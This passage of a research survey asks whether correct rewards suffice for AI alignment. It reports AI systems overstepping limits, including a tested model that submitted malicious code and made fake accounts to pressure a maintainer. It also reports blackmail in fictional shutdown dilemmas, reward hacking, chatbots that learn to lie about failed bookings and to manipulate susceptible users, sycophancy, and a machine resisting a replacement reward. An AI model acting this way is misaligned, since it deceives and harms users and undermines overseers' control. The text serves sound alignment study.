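The team had reported that training on honest solutions without the instruction led to nearly as much hacking as normal training on nothing but hacks. Another reader objected that the normal training kept the instruction, so it could have taught the model to hack only when told to. When the team removed the instruction in both cases, training on hacks led to more hacking than training on honest solutions. The objection weakens the comparison but does not explain why honest examples increased hacking.

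The experiment used only 146 examples and one type of task, and the researchers doubt that this mechanism explains why leading models hack today. The result still counts against a simple version of the claim, in which a reward is correct if it scores every answer correctly. A defender of the claim could reply that a truly correct reward would also penalise bad reasoning. That might work, but a model that loses points for writing down suspicious thoughts may learn to leave them out.

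### Describing bad behaviour as permitted

Adding an instruction can change what a model learns from bad behaviour, just as deleting one changed what a model learned from good behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn a narrow bad habit and then misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may go on to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

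In *inoculation prompting*, developers add a statement to the training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable, for instance that the model is allowed to exploit the tests in these coding tasks. The model still learns from the same outputs, but because it cheats with permission, it may be less likely to learn to cheat in other situations. Similarly, someone who bluffs at poker doesn't necessarily lie to friends. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used this method in reinforcement learning for its products.

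Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prevented the wider misbehaviour on ordinary questions in three training datasets. But the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the inoculating statement, even if the prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. Training models on their own outputs, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

Diluting the bad examples with good ones had a similar effect. The researchers trained models on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat, then asked them questions unrelated to programming. They also asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answers as Python code.

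| Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions, with up to 90% insecure code | In Python format, with 20% insecure code | In Python format, with 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested only with ordinary questions would conclude that both models were fine. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After training on this data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

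All these models learned from bad examples, so the experiments do not test what a correct reward would do. They are relevant because training on the same outputs led to different behaviour in other situations when the prompts paired with those outputs changed. Someone who knew only which outputs training had reinforced could not have predicted how the model would behave in those situations.

### Teaching the reasons

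If context and reasoning affect what a model learns from bad behaviour, designers may be able to use them to make good behaviour spread to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that support this. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system about to be shut down discovers that the engineer responsible is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

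Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to a gap in the models' safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. In the dilemmas, the model had tools and acted on its own. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems do in science fiction. In support, they found that it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

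The obvious first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI resisted the temptation, but this helped surprisingly little. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour across the three kinds of dilemma.

| Extra training | Amount of text, in millions of tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with more ethical reasoning | 30 | About 3% |
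| The same, with more examples | 85 | About 1% |
| Advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 | About 1% |

To get examples with more ethical reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and firmly opposed to deception, then deleted them before training. The team that trained GPT-4o-mini did almost the same thing with an instruction to pass the tests. Both teams kept only examples in which the model ended up acting properly, so a reward that looked only at the final action would have scored them all as correct. But GPT-4o-mini cheated more after training on reasoning about tests, while the other model behaved better after training on reasoning about ethics.

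The last row of the table is the best evidence that good conduct can carry over to unfamiliar situations. In the training examples for that row, a user faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice, with no tools and nothing at stake. The model trained on them also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour. The result depended on the quality of the advice. The researchers had a model revise each answer to fit Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

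Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so the test became less useful for finding problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the documents did not target these dilemmas. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which improved behaviour further.

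Most of these experiments trained models on examples rather than on rewards, so they support the claim only indirectly, though the researchers report similar effects from reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. The experiments suggest that a model can learn to behave well in situations its training never covered, but that giving a verdict on each action is a poor way to teach this. Selecting examples with the reward model that Anthropic was using for RLHF gave worse results than simply checking that the AI had resisted temptation. The researchers believe the reward model was a bad judge of these unfamiliar situations. They do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

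Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is less encouraging than the findings of Kutasov and colleagues but compatible with them, since they also found that some training improved behaviour on the test but little elsewhere. Their better methods succeeded on a few kinds of dilemma, mostly with older and smaller models, which does not show that the methods work in general. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it harder to check whether they have learned the right reasons.

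### Judging well and acting badly

A model could learn the reasons for good conduct well enough to explain them and still not act on them. Some evidence of this comes from an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic's public models have. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

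UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, which harmed nobody. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, but its arguments for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was a particularly clear case.

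The model could have sincerely believed the people were simulated, which would make it mistaken about the facts but not indifferent to harm. Its invalid arguments make this less plausible, since they look more like excuses for carrying on than reasons for the belief. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

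The incident counts against inferring good conduct from good moral judgement. It does not directly test the claim about correct rewards, because nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the rewards that shaped this behaviour were correct. A designer could use the model's own answers about harm as a reward and train its actions to match them. Even if those answers were accurate and the training worked in the situations it covered, the designer would still need evidence that the model's actions followed its judgement in other situations.

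## Whether human values stay fixed while a machine acts on them

In this section, a reward function learned from someone's choices is "correct" if it matches what that person valued when making them. Even a correct reward function can go out of date because people's values can change, and a machine that advises them every day may contribute to that change.

Russell left changing preferences to further research, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, with Russell among the authors, take up the problem. They add a variable θ to the usual states and actions. It stands for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how she judges events, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), and the machine's action can change θ as well as the world:

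T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = probability that action a leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′

Each version of the person now has a reward function that can score every step, including steps she lives through in a different frame of mind. The machine can follow a policy that is best by all of these reward functions, if one exists. Otherwise, the designers have to decide which version's judgement counts.

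### An assistant that makes its user easier to please

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant could do as she asks, or it could soothe her worries about her health and order fast food. Here are some made-up values for a week of each:

| | Healthy meals | Fast food and reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Alice | 5 | 0 |
| Relaxed Alice | −1 | 8 |

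Alice starts out concerned. A week of fast food and reassurance leaves her relaxed, and a week of healthy meals leaves her concerned. Relaxed Alice can get a reward of up to 8 a week, while concerned Alice can get only 5. The best four-week plan depends on whether relaxed or concerned Alice scores it.

| Who scores each week | Healthy meals throughout | Fast food throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Alice as she is that week | 20 | 24 |
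| Alice as she is at the end | 20 | 32 |
| Alice as she was at the start | 20 | 0 |

If Alice scores each week as she lives through it, the assistant is rewarded for changing her values. Having her score all the weeks at the end strengthens this incentive, even though people often judge better in hindsight, because with her changed values she also approves of the week in which the assistant changed them.

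Scoring by Alice's original values protects her here, but it also blocks changes she might welcome. If the designers had surveyed her while she was relaxed, fast food would score 32 and healthy meals −4. If a doctor later persuaded her to eat better, the assistant could score higher by talking her out of it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the reward model may not help, because if the assistant had soothed Alice, she would ask for fast food again.

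Maximising a person's original values can even give a machine a reason to change that person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he was living it. A machine that maximised his original reward would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Existing methods roughly resemble these three objectives. People click on what interests them at the time, so a recommender that maximises clicks over the long run resembles the first. RLHF can resemble the second, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Fitting a reward model once and then optimising against it for a long time resembles the third.

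A shorter planning period sometimes removes the incentive to influence people. If Alice scores each week as it comes, healthy meals score 10 to fast food's 8 over two weeks, but fast food leads 16 to 15 over three. However, a recommender that considers only the next click will show clickbait, while a longer planning period would let it account for the resulting loss of the user's trust.

### What the cautious objectives give up

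Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either rewards some questionable influence or rules out too much. A machine could judge its actions by the values a person would have developed without it, or avoid any policy that changes how that person's values develop. Either rule would give up much of the value of a machine tutor or therapist, whose purpose is partly to change people.

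Their own proposal is that a machine should act only if every version of the person would prefer this to having no machine. Suppose a week without the assistant is worth 3 to either Alice. Concerned Alice then rejects a plan of fast food, and relaxed Alice rejects a plan of healthy meals. For every two weeks of fast food, concerned Alice needs at least three healthy weeks, but relaxed Alice accepts at most two and a half. No mix satisfies both, so the assistant does nothing.

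No formula based on these scores alone could always make the right choice, as a pair of examples shows. In one, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and on the sofa, into exercising. Both examples use the same numbers:

| | Leave the person alone | Influence the person |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | −100 |
| After the change | −100 | 100 |

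Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the recommender, but any objective that depends only on the scores must treat the two alike. Designers could add information about how the influence works, such as whether it involves deception, but they would then be making a judgement about which kinds of influence are legitimate that is not contained in the scores.

A correct reward function may still be possible. Carroll and colleagues show that once designers have chosen how to score whole histories, including changes in the person, an ordinary reward function can express that choice if the state includes a record of the past. But a reward learned from Alice at one moment does not determine how they should score those histories.

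### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on approval teaches a real language model to exploit people. The users were simulated, and a second language model rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. Each round of training encouraged the behaviour in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and discouraged the behaviour in the worst-rated sixteenth.

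| Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants to give in to a harmful habit | Encourage it |
| A booking fails, and the user cannot see this | Say that it succeeded, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and rarely caused problems at first, except in some of the advice and political conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned to behave harmfully.

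At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers then made only some users susceptible, meaning they would approve of encouragement they should reject. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and behaved properly with the rest.

Invented ratings show why approval favours targeting susceptible users. Suppose a harmful reply gains 4 points with a susceptible user and loses 6 with anyone else. It raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is susceptible is above 60 per cent. If only 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a clue must be about 74 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance that far. In the main experiment, the clue was a note describing the user as gullible, but favourite colour also worked. When the researchers removed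 all clues from the opening message and made half the users susceptible, the chatbot had to identify them through conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with others.

The remedies worked poorly. Safety examples made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though they improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead.

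In most of these cases, the chatbot exploits a weakness the user already has rather than changing what the user values. The case closest to Alice's is the one about trying something harmful, because users who took the chatbot's advice gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues built that link into the simulation and acknowledge that it is unrealistic. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and use such an opportunity, but it doesn't show how often real users provide one.

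### Evidence from real users

Real people reward agreement less consistently than the simulated users did. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues examined three datasets of human preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). In the dataset with the largest overall gap, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in one dataset and a disadvantage of 2.3 in another.

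Putting a profile of the user just before the question had a clearer effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which 11 models, in 48 per cent of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from RLHF, since some found flattery in models that had not yet been trained with it.

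In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million user conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to hand over moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

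Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Optimising either signal could therefore make the problem worse. But Sharma and colleagues point out that some people may really want to defer, so the ratings do not show that users were wrong.

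### Gaps that law and custom fill

An employer writing a contract cannot foresee everything that might happen during the job, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a reward function has the same limitation. Economists call a contract *complete* if it covers every contingency, and real contracts almost never do. The parties fail to think of some cases, find others too much work to describe, and leave some open because they expect to know more later.

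Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in her way. The contract does not mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows that if she broke it, she could lose money, her reputation or her job, or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries across the room would knock the vase over.

Adding a penalty for broken vases would fix only this case. Most people would want the worker to hurry and forget about the vase if the boxes held equipment for an emergency operation, but perhaps not if the vase was sacred to the patients. The worker can judge such cases because she can predict what her community would condemn, and where she cannot predict this, courts and lawyers can settle the question.

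Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose giving machines a similar ability to predict what a community would judge wrong, and penalising them for actions it would condemn. This differs from learning individual preferences, because norms arise from how people respond to one another. It also copes with some changes in values, since the machine would consult current norms instead of a record of old ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether machines would need courts of their own.

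The proposal has the same weakness as letting Alice score each week as it comes. If a machine loses ten points for anything the community would condemn, it can avoid the penalty equally well by behaving well or by persuading the community not to mind. A worker with a box has little power to change what her society thinks of broken vases, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may have more. It could gradually weaken a norm, as Spizzirri's assistant gradually weakens the meaning of consent. Courts help with human contracts partly because neither party controls them, so whatever does the same job for a machine would also have to be beyond the machine's influence.

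Employers and workers can also renegotiate, but the old contract affects how willing each side is to accept a new one. Similarly, a capable machine that maximises a reward function may resist a replacement function that would lead it to score lower on the original.

### Thinking about values before acting on them

People can change their values without abandoning them, for example by working out in more detail what they already care about. London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that, under certain conditions, doing this before acting has strictly positive expected value.

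Suppose a woman values helping her elderly father at 6, without having thought about how. She could visit him or pay for a carer. She expects that on reflection one of these will turn out to be worth 9 and the other 3, but does not yet know which. If she chooses now, she gets 6 on average. If she reflects first, she can choose the option worth 9. In general, if u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two options after reflection and q is the probability of the first, then

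E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂] = value before reflection

The equality is an assumption, which London and Mohseni call the refinement reflection principle, that she does not expect reflection to change how much she values helping overall. The inequality requires some chance that the two options differ in value. The theorem also assumes that reflection involves no loss. If it does, and each round helps less than the last, she should stop once the expected gain from another round falls below the loss.

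Reflection can also avoid some conflicts between values that have no common measure. Someone torn between honesty and kindness may think she must either criticise a friend's work or keep quiet. On reflection, she may realise that private criticism with practical suggestions is both more honest and kinder than silence. London and Mohseni prove that such a discovery has a positive probability as long as she has not ruled it out.

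This supports the advice not to freeze a reward function too early, though the paper's "refine, then maximize" still allows maximising later. The theorem does not cover Alice, because London and Mohseni exclude experiences that transform a person's preferences. If Alice could foresee that talking to the assistant would make her value fast food more, the reflection principle would fail. The theorem also measures the gain by the person's own standards, so a cruel person who reflected on what she enjoys might only become better at cruelty.

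### What an earlier century would have fixed in place

A machine that learned people's values perfectly would still behave unethically if those values were wrong. Suppose designers in Britain in 1750 had fitted a reward model to the judgements of merchants, judges and clergymen. Slave trading was legal and many respectable people invested in it, so the model would probably have scored a slaving voyage as ordinary business. It would also have given a favourable score to a husband's legal control over his wife's property. A powerful machine that maximised this reward would have had an incentive to prevent the petitions, boycotts and revolts that helped to end slavery, because they threatened things the model scored highly.

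Part of the error would have been in the choice of raters. Enslaved people did not need moral progress to know that slavery was wrong, and including them would have changed the data. But a wider sample does not solve every such problem, because animals and people not yet born cannot act as raters.

A defender could reply that the designers should have learned people's principles instead of their verdicts, but the machine would still have needed a normative assumption to decide between the two when they conflicted. Many who accepted slavery also believed in treating others as they would wish to be treated, and a machine that applied this principle consistently might have condemned slavery before they did. However, the data would have contained both the principle and the verdicts that conflicted with it, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot supply the kind of assumption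 needed to treat the verdicts as mistakes.

Fixed values can also protect people, because moral change is not always progress. A machine with a reward function learned in a tolerant decade might resist persecution in the next. Designers who want a machine to allow moral improvement and resist moral decline need some way to tell them apart.

### What people would want on reflection

One answer is to define the reward by what people would endorse under better conditions. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*: what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. "Coherent" refers to the points on which their extrapolated wishes agree. Under this definition, a reward is correct if it matches those wishes, whatever people say today. The definition stays the same while the machine's estimate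 of those wishes improves, so designers in 1750 could have adopted it without committing the machine to slavery. The assistant would also get no reward for soothing Alice unless a better-informed Alice would have wanted that.

Nobody can survey these improved people, so the machine would have to infer what they would want from the feedback of people who are biased and poorly informed. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers can specify those biases well enough. They compare the proposal to the philosophical theory of an ideal observer, who in one version knows and perceives everything. They conclude that no real person could reach such a state.

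Defenders can accept that the machine could not calculate extrapolated wishes exactly. It could learn about them, much as a machine in an assistance game learns about a person's present reward, and avoid acting on any question where its estimates differ widely. This would make it more cautious, but it would still need sound starting beliefs about how reflection works.

Designers who want a machine to act on the values people would hold after reflection have to make moral choices, because people can reflect in many ways. Someone who spends a year with farm animals and then a year with struggling farmers may reach a different view of meat from someone who does the same in reverse order. If both have reflected well, the designers must either choose an order or accept that there is no single answer. People might also agree on very little after reflection, which would leave the machine with few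 instructions.

Carroll and colleagues add that maximising even the right reward function could lead a machine to turn people away from the values in that function, just as serving the would-be poet's ambition leaves him disliking life as a poet. The machine's authority is also in question, because if Alice rejects a plan that her better-informed self would endorse, a machine that carries it out anyway overrules a real person on behalf of a hypothetical one. A designer could add that idealised people would want machines to respect the refusals of actual people. Perhaps they would, but nobody can check this prediction about their values by asking them.
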